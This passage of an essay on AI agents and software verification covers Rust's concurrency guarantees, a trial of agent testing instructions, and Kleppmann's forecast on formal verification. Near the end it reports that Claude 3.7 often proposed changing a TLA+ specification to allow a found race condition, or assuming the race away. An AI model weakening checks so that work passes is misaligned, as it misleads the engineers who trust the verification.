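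The shared database or engine can also have bugs. Jepsen found that the workflow engine Conductor could lose jobs, and that MariaDB's cluster could lose updates even without faults. But a bug in a shared component needs only one fix, and the company can test that component much more thoroughly than it could test 200 separate services.

Suppose this approach leaves 20 services with risky logic of their own, plus ten shared components. Checking all 30 every week, with 1.5 hours of review each time, would take 2,340 hours a year, compared with 15,600 for the original 200 services. The company could also have its build system reject code that starts threads or takes locks outside the approved libraries. This rule is easy to automate and doesn't depend on an agent's judgement.

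A programming language can also help. Rust's compiler normally allows either one writer or any number of readers for a piece of data at a time, so threads that share changeable data must use a lock or another approved type. An unprotected version of the shared counter would not compile. This rules out data races, except through mistakes in code marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for some of the safety rules that the compiler normally enforces.

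But a thread can read the counter under a lock, release the lock, and take it again to write the old value plus 1. Another thread may have added 1 in between, and that update is then lost without any data race. Rust also accepts code in which two threads deadlock by taking two locks in opposite orders, or a server confirms a write before saving it to disk.

Specula's results suggest how many bugs in Rust code are left for other methods to find. Of the 249 bugs it found, 83 were in the 19 projects written entirely in Rust. Some of those projects contain `unsafe` code, and not every bug depends on timing. Another bug was in a Rust module of the network operating system SONiC. The module notifies every component that depends on a backup group when it sets the group up, but notifies none of them when it shuts the group down, so they keep running as if the group still existed. The compiler can't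 detect the missing message.

### Telling an agent which method to use

A company could try to save expert time by telling its agents to use a good method. In September 2026, the programmer Dan Luu published a trial of 30 sets of instructions, including "use TLA+", "use property-based testing" and no testing advice. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a Rust program for Zstd, a data-compression format. Each set of instructions had 160 runs, half at medium effort and half at a much higher setting. A run succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test.

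None of the instructions did much better than the rest, and giving agents no advice scored above average. Agents mostly wrote their usual tests and used the requested tool only superficially. With the proof tool Verus, they tended to prove facts about things that rarely cause bugs. One proof assumed that three numbers were within a limit and concluded that they were within that limit.

With TLA+, 159 of the 160 runs produced some kind of model, but only 30 modelled the parts of the format where bugs were common. Luu found no case where a problem in the model led the agent to change the Rust code. Kani, a model checker that works on Rust code directly, led to one important correction in 160 runs.

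The compression task is a poor test of TLA+, which is most useful when events can happen in many orders. Luu also wrote up the results quickly and warns against reading much into the exact ranking. But the agents' behaviour fits the Specula experiments, in which access to standard TLA+ tools made little difference until the agents also had a detailed procedure. In Luu's experience, a few more sentences of guidance after seeing what an agent has done can improve its testing a lot. That guidance also takes expert time, though a company can reuse a good procedure across many services.

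### Will formal verification become mainstream?

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. The best argument is economic. Researchers took 20 person-years to prove that seL4, the core of an operating system, was correct, or about half a person-day for each of its 8,700 lines of C. The proof was 200,000 lines long. For most software, bugs cost less than a proof would. If AI makes proofs cheap, many more programs become worth verifying. AI is also well suited to the work, because a proof checker rejects wrong proofs and the agent can try again.

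AI-written code also increases the demand for proofs. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code, and thinks developers may eventually stop reading it, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

Results from 2026 support the claim about cost. For example, the AI system IDS wrote a small key-value store and proved it correct for $148. But leading AI models still fail to prove many properties of larger protocols.

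The main objection is that somebody still has to decide what to prove. *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (Computer Things, 2025) describes a mid-2025 trial in which Claude 3.7 was good at fixing syntax, explaining counterexamples and translating a precise description into TLA+. But when asked to suggest properties, it mostly suggested trivial ones or ones tied to details of the code. When the model checker found a race condition, Claude often proposed changing the specification to allow the race, or adding an assumption that the race never happens.

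Newer agents, including Specula's, are much better at this. But even a better agent can't discover a decision nobody has made, such as what should happen to an order a customer cancels during packing. It can suggest likely answers, but someone responsible for the service has to choose one.

Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, but argues that writing one is far easier than writing a proof by hand. That is true, and it matters most for shared components. A few properties, such as "a confirmed write is never lost", apply to thousands of databases and queues, so many systems can reuse one careful statement of them. Kleppmann is therefore probably right about this kind of software, and verification could become common there within a few years. Most business services have their own rules, and proofs may become easy to produce long before companies have written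 down what they want proved.
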